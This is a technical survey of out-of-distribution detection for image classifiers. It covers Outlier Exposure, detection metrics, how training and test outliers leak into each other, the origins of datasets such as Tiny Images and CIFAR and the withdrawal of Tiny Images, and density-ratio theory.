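# Outlier datasets used to train out-of-distribution detectors, and whether they leak into the test sets

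## How detectors are trained on outliers and scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. For example, the standard dataset CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. A classifier trained on it has to spread its probability over those ten classes even when the picture shows a house number or a bottle. Images of the ten classes are the in-distribution data, and images of house numbers or bottles are OOD inputs, or outliers. A detector computes an outlier score for each image and flags the image if the score passes a threshold.

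Some detectors are trained only on in-distribution images. Others are also trained on example outliers, usually photographs from a large public collection, and this tends to improve their results on the standard tests a lot. But the tests also use images from public collections, sometimes the same ones or similar ones. A good result can therefore mean that the detector works on unfamiliar images in general, or only that its training covered the kind of image in the test.

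### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images

A classifier computes one raw number per class, called the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum to give probabilities. With ten classes, a logit that is 2.25 higher than each of the other nine gives its class a probability of 0.51, and doubling the lead to 4.5 raises that to 0.91. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to the fast growth of the exponential. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%.

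*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero). Under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input makes the network's confidence, the softmax probability of its top class, tend to 1. This happens because the network is piecewise linear. As the scaling factor grows, the input eventually stays inside one linear piece, where the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. For the CIFAR-10 network, random noise typically needed scaling up about eightfold to reach 99.9% confidence, which in most cases takes it out of the range of valid images. But the same network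 was also overconfident on valid images. Its average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on house numbers from the SVHN dataset and 82.5% on smoothed noise.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the problem to what the classifier has to learn. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish them. If an airplane has some of those features, the network may label it "dog" with high confidence, since nothing in its training discouraged this. On this view, a better scoring formula can't fully fix the problem, because the network may not contain the information needed to tell the airplane from a dog.

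The simplest detector uses the confidence anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes the probability of the winning class and treats low values as suspicious. Written as an outlier score, with $f_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$ on image $x$, it is

$$s(x) = -\max_c f_c(x).$$

MSP works better than you might expect from the 91% figure, because it only needs outliers to get lower confidence than familiar images. One CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, but it was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random scene about 95% of the time. MSP does much worse on harder material. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with MSP and three related scores. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, these scores also accepted more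 than 60% of the outliers on average.

### The Outlier Exposure objective

If ordinary training gives the network no reason to be unsure about outliers, one can add a reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a method they named Outlier Exposure (OE). They took a trained classifier and trained it for a few more passes on two streams of images, labelled in-distribution images and unlabelled training outliers (other papers call these auxiliary outliers). For classification the network minimises

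$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy: for an in-distribution image $x$ with correct class $y$, the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability on that class. It falls to zero as the classifier becomes confident and right. The second term runs over training outliers $x'$. It is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ to the classifier's output, which for $k$ classes means

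$$H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \log f_c(x').$$

This is smallest when every class gets probability $1/k$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that classification accuracy would barely change, using 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

Suppose there are ten classes and, for an outlier image, the network assigns probability 0.91 to "truck" and 0.01 to each of the other nine. The logarithms of 0.91 and 0.01 are −0.09 and −4.61, so the outlier loss is (0.09 + 9 × 4.61)/10, or about 4.15. A uniform prediction, with 0.1 for each class, gives a loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.30, which is the lowest value this term can take. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the outlier adds 2.08 to the total loss under the "truck" prediction and 1.15 under the uniform one. Nearly all of the excess comes from the nine small probabilities.

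The slope of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $f_c(x') - 1/k$. This is 0.81 for "truck", so training lowers that logit sharply. It is −0.09 for each of the other nine classes, so training raises their logits slightly. The changes stop when all ten logits are equal. As the outlier's MSP score moves from −0.91 towards −0.10, the outlier becomes easier to tell from an in-distribution image that the model classifies confidently.

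After OE training, detection can still use the MSP score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the negated outlier loss, $-H(\mathcal{U}; f(x))$, usually works somewhat better as a score because it takes into account all the class probabilities, not just the largest. $D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ can consist of noise-like outliers or whole image collections, and the training objective is the same for either. That objective lowers the network's confidence only on the training outliers, so whether the effect carries over to other outliers has to be tested.

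*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form of the objective and includes plain OE among its baselines.

### AUROC and FPR95

One of the two most commonly reported metrics is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a random outlier a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution image. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

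Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two outliers score 0.3 and 0.9. Pairing each outlier with each in-distribution image gives six pairs. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all three in-distribution images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. The outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the second outlier had scored 0.41 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would still be 5/6, even though the outlier would have scored only slightly higher than the nearest in-distribution image. A deployed detector needs one particular threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and propose a metric that penalises poor separation.

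FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate, the share of negatives wrongly taken for positives, at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Unfortunately, papers disagree about which class is positive:

- With outliers as positives, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues define it this way.
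- With in-distribution images as positives, it is the share of outliers that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use this version.

The five scores above show the difference. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all of them. To catch both outliers, the threshold must drop to 0.3, which makes the in-distribution image at 0.4 a false alarm. That is one of the three in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 33%. To accept all three in-distribution images, the detector must let through everything up to 0.4, including the outlier at 0.3. That is one of the two outliers, so FPR95 is 50% for the same detector. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is flipped.

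Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers in this field cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. This makes results easy to misread. For OE on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 9.5% and Shen and colleagues report 13.8%. The two figures are based on opposite definitions, different test sets and different training outliers, so the gap between them means very little. One practical advantage of the second definition is that anyone can set its threshold from in-distribution images alone.

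### Training, tuning and test outliers

An outlier set can be used at three stages, and much of the confusion about leakage comes from failing to distinguish them. *Training outliers* are the images in the second term of the OE objective, and they change the network's weights. Researchers use *tuning outliers* to choose settings such as $\lambda$ or a threshold, or to decide which saved copy of the network to keep, but these images never enter the objective. They use *test outliers* to compute the AUROC and FPR95 they report.

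Hendrycks and colleagues used different outliers for training, tuning and testing. They trained their CIFAR classifiers on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small images from the web. For tuning, they made outliers by generating random noise, blending two in-distribution images, cutting images into 16 patches and shuffling the patches, and inverting colours. For testing, they used other datasets, including textures, scenes and the SVHN house numbers.

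Test outliers also differ in difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, sorts them into *near* and *far* groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, which resemble the in-distribution images, while the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. An average over both groups can hide the fact that a detector does well only on the far group.

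### Four kinds of overlap

The crudest form of leakage is *image overlap*, where the same picture, or nearly the same one, is in both the training outliers and the test outliers. 80 Million Tiny Images contains the pictures of CIFAR-10 and of the related CIFAR-100, which often supplies the test outliers for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Training on the raw collection would therefore teach the network to be unsure about pictures that are also in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures before training.

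Deleting duplicates does not remove *class overlap*, where the two sets contain different pictures of the same kind of thing. If the training outliers and the test outliers include different photographs of bottles, the network has in effect been trained to treat bottles as outliers. The first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. Zhang and colleagues write that it "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem", and they now require training and test outliers to share no categories.

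In *source overlap*, the training and test outliers may have entirely different content, but they come from one collection or were resized or compressed in the same way. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made several widely used test sets by shrinking larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. If a researcher shrinks the training outliers with the same routine, a network could learn the traces of shrinking and flag the test images because of them. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when they tried noise-distorted images as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

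*Tuning overlap* occurs when researchers choose a detector's settings using samples of the test outliers. It can occur even when the detector isn't trained on outliers. ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed, has two settings: a temperature that flattens the softmax and the size of a small change to the input image. For each test outlier set, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes on them, and scored the best pair on the remaining images. They therefore chose the settings for each test using images from the same outlier set. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant for ODIN, so tuning overlap doesn't necessarily distort results much. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless declined to compare their results directly with results obtained this way.

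A detector is meant to catch inputs its designers did not foresee. If they knew which outliers would appear, they could collect examples and train an ordinary classifier to recognise them. The outlier exposure (OE) objective was meant for unforeseen outliers, so Hendrycks and colleagues specify training outliers "disjoint" from the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead describes standard OE as permitting partial overlap, argues that overlap would inflate AUROC, and imposes a stricter rule of training on far outliers when testing on near ones, and vice versa.

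An experiment by Hein and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect in an extreme case. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about smoothed noise, using an objective much like that of OE, and then tested it on new noise generated the same way. AUROC rose from 82.7% to 100%, so a test on noise alone would have made the detector look perfect. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look nothing like noise, AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.0%. The training did help with at least one other kind of outlier, raising AUROC on SVHN house numbers from 85.0% to 97.8%.

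## Where Tiny Images, CIFAR, SVHN and MNIST come from and how they are used

Researchers built these four collections to study object or digit recognition, and only later used them to train or test outlier detectors. Their origins matter for leakage because the collections aren't all independent. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, which supplied the training outliers for the original Outlier Exposure (OE) experiments.

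### 80 Million Tiny Images

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman investigated how many pictures a computer needs to recognise objects by lookup. Given a new picture, their method finds the most similar pictures in the collection and uses their labels. This only works if most new pictures have a close match in the collection, so they wanted tens of millions of images. A 2007 technical report, *Tiny images*, had already set out the idea.

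Torralba and colleagues shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels in colour to make that many images manageable. Six volunteers sorted images into 15 kinds of scene, and their accuracy on the shrunken colour versions was only 7% below their accuracy at full resolution. The researchers concluded that 32 by 32 was about the smallest size worth using.

80 Million Tiny Images collected its images by searching for all 75,846 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. Over eight months, searches on seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, produced 97,245,098 downloaded images. Deleting blank images and repeats found under the same noun left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns, an average of 1,056 per noun and a maximum of 3,000 for any one noun.

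Each image in Tiny Images is labeled with the noun used to search for it, and nobody checked whether the picture matched. The nouns cover more than objects. Torralba and colleagues mention streets, beaches and mountains, so the collection includes the kind of scenery that several test outlier sets contain.

They did not remove duplicates *across* nouns, because finding them in a collection this large was too hard. The same photograph of a warship could therefore appear under both "frigate" and "warship", so anyone who wants to delete a particular picture has to look for every copy.

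### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

One title causes a lot of confusion about who made what. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, introduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a citation of this report can look like a citation for Tiny Images itself. But Krizhevsky did not collect Tiny Images, and he credits it to groups at MIT and New York University. The download page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, names Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton as the creators of the two CIFAR sets. (Tiny ImageNet, which comes up below, is different again. It is a 200-class selection from ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and has nothing to do with Tiny Images.)

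Krizhevsky was mainly interested in networks that learn visual features from unlabelled pictures, and he trained most of his on about 2 million tiny images. He needed reliable labels to test whether the features helped with recognition, so he and his colleagues paid students to produce them.

Each student got one class, such as "ship", and looked through all the images found with that search term. Since the collection has at most about 3,000 images per term, the students also went through narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". They rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one prominent object of the class. Under their instructions, wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky then checked every label himself and removed duplicates, using a pixel comparison loose enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file.

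CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes, split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 was built the same way and has 600 images in each of 100 classes, with the same split. Both keep the 32 by 32 format.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, and Krizhevsky pointed out that CIFAR-100 images "can be used as negative examples for CIFAR-10". His example shows how similar these negatives can be to CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from both "automobile" and "truck". A detector for CIFAR-10 is therefore supposed to flag a pickup truck as an outlier but accept a family car or a lorry.

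CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together have 120,000 images, about 0.15% of Tiny Images. A random sample of a million training outliers from the raw collection would therefore include about 1,500 CIFAR images. Removing them requires a list of individual images, because filtering by noun misses some. For example, deleting the images filed under "ship" would leave many CIFAR ships that came from narrower search terms. Krizhevsky hosts a list for CIFAR-100, compiled by Sivan Sabato, which gives each image's position in Tiny Images, or a zero if the image isn't from there.

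### SVHN and MNIST

The Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) came from work at Google on reading house numbers in street photographs, partly to place addresses more accurately on maps (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011, *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*). Computers could already read handwritten digits almost perfectly, but signs photographed from the street were much harder because of blur, odd lighting and varied lettering.

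Netzer and colleagues ran an automatic detector over Street View images from cities in several countries. They set its threshold low to catch unusual signs, so 99% of the patches it found weren't house numbers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, removed those and transcribed the rest. In the version most people use, each image is a single digit, cropped to a square and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The median digit was about 28 pixels tall in the original photographs, but heights ranged from 9 to 403 pixels, so some images are heavily enlarged and others heavily reduced.

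The dataset has three parts:

- 73,257 digits for training
- 26,032 digits for testing
- 531,131 "extra" digits for further training

For the extra part, Netzer and colleagues raised the detector's threshold, which made its detections about five times as precise but found only about half as many of the real signs. The extra digits are therefore easier to read. "Trained on SVHN" can mean 73,257 digits or 604,388, depending on whether a paper includes the extra digits. On the test digits, the best of the original methods reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with an estimated 98.0% for people.

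Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled MNIST in the 1990s to compare methods for reading digits. They used handwriting that the US standards agency NIST had gathered from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. By the early 2010s, there was little room for improvement on it. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) reduced a standard network's errors on the 10,000 test images from 160 to about 110.

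SVHN digits have the same size and colour format as CIFAR images. MNIST digits are smaller and greyscale, so researchers have to enlarge or pad them and copy the grey values into three colour channels before giving them to a CIFAR classifier. The resulting images show bright strokes on a black background and look very different from those in CIFAR.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Vinay Prabhu, of the start-up UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, published the audit *Large image datasets* in June 2020. They found that Tiny Images used racist and misogynistic slurs as class names. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Birhane's research centre added that the people pictured, some of them children, had never consented to being in the dataset (Science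 Foundation Ireland, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, 2020).

The slurs came from WordNet, because the collection procedure automatically used every non-abstract noun in it and nobody screened the list for offensive words. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, notes that the offensive labels stayed in the dataset uncensored until it was withdrawn.

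Prabhu and Birhane had recommended deleting the offensive classes, but Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew the whole dataset. In a statement that TNW (2020) reproduced, they said that there were too many images to inspect, and that people often can't tell what a picture shows at 32 by 32 pixels, so even a full manual check would not guarantee that every offensive image was removed. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete any copies.

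This reasoning slightly undercuts the original design. The volunteers in the scene experiment did well because they only had to pick one of 15 categories. Deciding whether an unknown tiny picture is offensive is much harder. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also notes that no group of people ever agreed on the labels, so their accuracy is unknown.

OE trains on the outlier images but not their labels, so the slurs among the labels don't enter the training. Repeating the original experiment still requires a copy of Tiny Images, which its creators have asked everyone to delete.

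Copies remained easy to get. Hendrycks and colleagues still link to a mirror of the full collection from their code repository, alongside a smaller filtered set for people who would rather not use the full one. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for building detectors, still includes a loader for all 79,302,017 images. Its documentation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, includes a mirror link and a warning that the dataset's creators discourage its use. By default the loader skips CIFAR images, using a list of their positions like Sabato's, but any copies of those images filed under other nouns remain in the data.

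CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained available. Their classes are ordinary things like frogs and lamps, and people had checked the images. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry mentions the withdrawal of the parent collection, Tiny Images, and warns that images from the web may contain sensitive material.

### What replaced it

The closest substitute is 300K Random Images, which contains 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, about one in 264. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out images with divisive metadata and images of classes found in CIFAR or in two scene datasets, Places and LSUN. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses it instead of the full collection, citing the withdrawal. This arguably isn't quite what the creators asked for, since the subset is still a copy of part of their dataset.

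The other substitutes come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs also organised by WordNet nouns. Its best-known subset, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images.

- **Downsampled ImageNet** is ImageNet-1K shrunk to thumbnail size, for example 32 by 32 pixels. This makes it a convenient match for CIFAR classifiers, but it includes many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat and ship, all of which are familiar classes for CIFAR-10.
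- **TIN-597** is a set of small images from 597 classes. Zhang and colleagues supply it with OpenOOD v1.5 as training outliers for CIFAR classifiers.
- **ImageNet-800**, also from OpenOOD v1.5, is for classifiers trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The other 800 classes serve as training outliers.
- **ImageNet-21K-P** is a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection. It drops the rarest classes and keeps roughly 11,000. Researchers use it when all of ImageNet-1K is in-distribution.

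ImageNet-21K-P poses the same problem as Tiny Images, but on a larger scale. ImageNet-1K is part of the full ImageNet collection, just as CIFAR is part of Tiny Images, so researchers must remove the ImageNet-1K classes before using the rest as outliers.

Moving to ImageNet does not avoid the ethical criticism either. VentureBeat listed photographs taken up women's skirts among the contents of Tiny Images, but Prabhu and Birhane's recommendations place such photographs, along with pornographic ones, in ImageNet-1K. ImageNet's creators reported in 2019 that 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people might have offensive labels, and said they would remove them. ImageNet's advantage for this purpose is that its images are large enough for people to inspect.

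### Which dataset plays which role

The same dataset can be in-distribution data in one experiment and a source of outliers in another. The table gives one paper for each use. A dash means the table has no example of that use, though one may well exist. The last two rows list common test sets of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365) and of close-ups of surfaces (Textures). *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests its CIFAR detectors on all four, plus SVHN.

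| Dataset | In-distribution | Training outliers | Tuning outliers | Test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | – | Hendrycks and colleagues | – | – |
| 300K Random Images | – | Tamang and colleagues | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Shen and colleagues | – | Hendrycks and colleagues (altered copies) | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | – | – | Hein and colleagues |
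| SVHN | Tamang and colleagues | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| MNIST | Hendrycks and Gimpel | – | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
| Downsampled ImageNet | Tamang and colleagues | – | – | – |
| TIN-597 | – | Zhang and colleagues | – | – |
| ImageNet-800 | – | Zhang and colleagues | – | – |
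| ImageNet-1K | Shen and colleagues | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-21K-P | – | Shen and colleagues | – | – |
| LSUN and iSUN | – | – | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| Textures and Places365 | – | – | – | Yang and colleagues |

Tiny ImageNet needs the most attention because it appears in every column. Shen and colleagues train on it and leave it out of their tests, so it doesn't leak into the tests in their own paper. But OpenOOD v1.5 includes Tiny ImageNet in its near-OOD group for CIFAR-10, so scoring their trained detector on that benchmark would test it on the same dataset it had learned to treat as outliers.

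In a single paper, Tamang and colleagues use SVHN as in-distribution data for one classifier and as test outliers for others. They take outliers for scoring only from the test portion of each dataset, which for SVHN means the 26,032 harder digits and none of the "extra" ones.

### Training outliers in current use

Since the withdrawal, papers have trained the same methods with different outliers. In 2024, Tamang and colleagues retrained OE and three of its successors with 300K Random Images. Two of those successors, MixOE and DivOE, also appear in the 2026 comparison by Shen and colleagues, which uses Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers for CIFAR-10. A row labelled "DivOE, CIFAR-10" in a results table can therefore refer to two rather different detectors.

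For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues use ImageNet-21K-P. They say their setup mostly follows the DivOE paper's, which suggests that these choices are a shared convention. Still, a single paper from 2026 can't show how common they are, or whether 300K Random Images has fallen out of use.

Shen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which all the training images came from ImageNet-1K, with 100 classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as outliers. The split resembles OpenOOD's ImageNet-800, which pairs its 800 outlier classes with 200 in-distribution classes instead of 100. Because both sets of training images came from the same collection, the network can't easily separate them by traces of resizing or compression. The test outliers still came from other collections: photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and Textures.

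## Theory: what a detector learns from its training outliers

Training the same method on two different outlier sets produces two different detectors. With unlimited data, a detector learns to compare how common an image is in the in-distribution data with how common it is among the detector's training outliers. The test outliers don't affect what it learns, so how well it detects them depends on how well the training outliers represent them.

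### The best detector for a given outlier set

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of in-distribution images and outliers, meaning how common images like $x$ are in each. Flagging the images near $x$ catches outliers in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and raises false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. To catch the most outliers for a fixed number of false alarms, a detector should start with the images where the density ratio

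$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

is lowest and work upwards. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It holds at every false alarm rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC on outliers drawn from $p_{\text{out}}$.

A network can learn this ranking without knowing either density. Suppose it has a single output, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and trains on a mixture with $\lambda$ outliers for every in-distribution image. If a share $q$ of the training examples at $x$ are in-distribution, an output of $\hat q$ has an expected cross-entropy loss of $-q\log\hat q-(1-q)\log(1-\hat q)$. This is lowest at $\hat q = q$, so the ideal output is

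$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}.$$

This rises with $r(x)$ for any $\lambda$, so it ranks images in the same order as the density ratio. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) compares other detectors with this binary discriminator.

Even some detectors trained without outliers fit the formula. A density model scores images by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ alone, which gives the same ranking as $r(x)$ when $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, meaning that the training outliers are uniform random noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise. Its AUROC was 100% on noise but 47% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing.

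### A one-dimensional illustration

This example is an illustration, not an experiment. Let each "image" be a single number, with in-distribution data from the normal distribution $N(0,1)$ (mean 0, variance 1) and training outliers from $N(3,1)$. The density ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}} = e^{4.5-3x}.$$

It falls steadily as $x$ grows, so the best detector gives larger numbers higher outlier scores. If the test outliers also come from $N(3,1)$, a random outlier minus a random in-distribution point follows $N(3,2)$. This difference is positive with probability $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the AUROC is 0.98.

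If the test outliers instead come from $N(-3,1)$, the AUROC drops to 0.02, even though they are just as far from the in-distribution data. The detector scores these outliers as more in-distribution than the in-distribution data itself, because $r$ is about 730,000 at $x=-3$ and only 90 at $x=0$.

Training outliers from $N(0,9)$, which has the same mean as the in-distribution data but a variance of 9, give $r(x)=3e^{-4x^2/9}$. The best detector then scores numbers by their distance from zero, so it catches outliers on both sides.

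| Training outliers | What the detector flags | AUROC on $N(3,1)$ | AUROC on $N(-3,1)$ | AUROC on $N(0,9)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(3,1)$ | Large numbers | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| $N(0,9)$ | Numbers far from zero | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Training on the broad set lowers the score by about 0.02 on the right-hand outliers and raises it by 0.95 on the left-hand ones. The resulting detector scores lowest on new outliers from its own training distribution, because many of these fall near zero, among the in-distribution data. So performance on held-out training outliers can overstate or understate performance on other outliers.

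Real classifiers don't always fail this badly. When Hein and colleagues trained on smoothed noise, AUROC on CIFAR-100 barely changed. One likely reason is that their detector, like OE, still used the classifier's confidence, which carries information of its own.

### What OE and a background class estimate

OE has no separate output for "outlier", so it is less obvious what it estimates. At a given $x$, a share $q(x)$ of the training examples are in-distribution, with true class probabilities $g_c(x)$. The rest are outliers, whose target is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ classes. The two cross-entropy terms add up to one cross-entropy against a blend of these targets, so the ideal network outputs the blend:

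$$f_c(x) = q(x)\,g_c(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{k}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ in the OE objective plays the same role as the mixing ratio above. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images, which amounts to treating outliers as half as common as in-distribution images.

Taking the largest class probability gives OE's implicit familiarity score:

$$q(x)\Big[\max_c g_c(x)-\frac1k\Big]+\frac1k.$$

A third approach gives the classifier an extra "background" class for outliers. One minus the probability of that class is $q(x)$, the same score the binary discriminator gives. The detector can instead use the largest probability among the real classes, which is $q(x)\max_c g_c(x)$.

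These scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes, and image A has $q=0.5$ and a top class probability $\max_c g_c$ of 0.9, while image B has $q=0.95$ and a top class probability of 0.5. The discriminator ranks B as more familiar (0.95 against 0.5), and so does the product (0.475 against 0.45). But OE ranks A as more familiar (0.50 against 0.48), because it gives more weight to the classifier's confidence and less to the comparison with the training outliers.

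If the test outliers match the training outliers, $q(x)$ alone is the best score, and multiplying it by the classifier's confidence only distorts it. If they don't match, the confidence may help. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a background-class network on CIFAR-10, with outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, and tested both scores at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. On held-out OpenImages pictures, 0.05% of outliers were accepted with $q(x)$ and 1.65% with the product. On CIFAR-100 the product did better, with 55% accepted against 72% for $q(x)$. But $q(x)$ did better on SVHN (2.4% against 7.5%), even though SVHN wasn't among the training outliers either.

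Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the three methods hardly differed. OE missed 19.5% of outliers, a discriminator that shared its network with a classifier missed 18.9%, and the background class missed 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on the score. An ordinary classifier missed 60.8%. So for these three methods, the choice of training outliers probably matters more than the choice of objective.

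Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate an exception with a hypothetical classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so the correct prediction for a photo of that side is uniform. If the training outliers are poker chips, OE teaches the network to give uniform predictions for those too, so its score can't separate poker chips from the common side of the coin. A discriminator or a classifier with a background class can separate them.

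All these formulas describe the ideal network with unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to it can be arbitrarily slow. The ratio is also undefined where both densities are zero, so for images unlike anything in either training set, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, given its architecture and training.

### The Gaussian analysis in ATOM

Some formal results cover test outliers that differ from the training outliers, but they need further assumptions. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that trains on the outliers the current detector classifies with the least confidence, and analyses a simplified version of it.

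In their model, in-distribution data follow a Gaussian $N(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball and flags the rest. Nearly all the in-distribution data lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre. Test outliers may follow *any* distribution, provided almost all of it lies beyond that distance plus a margin of $\gamma\sigma$ and an allowance for adversarial changes to the images. The main task is therefore to locate the centre to within about $\gamma\sigma$.

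With in-distribution data alone, roughly $d/\gamma^2$ samples are enough to do this. With enough training outliers on a sphere just outside the data, roughly $d/\gamma^4$ in-distribution samples suffice. For $d=3{,}072$, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image, and $\gamma=d^{1/8}$, or about 2.7, the number falls from about 410 samples to about 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The outliers have to surround the data for this to work. Chen and colleagues assume that the density of outliers everywhere on the sphere is at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density. They then add many very distant outliers and some stray in-distribution samples. The distant outliers are useless because good and bad detectors both reject them, and the stray samples penalize detectors that correctly accept them. Keeping only outliers at a moderate distance from the estimated centre restores the guarantee,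 but the number of outliers needed grows with the inverse square of the useful share, so halving that share quadruples the number needed.

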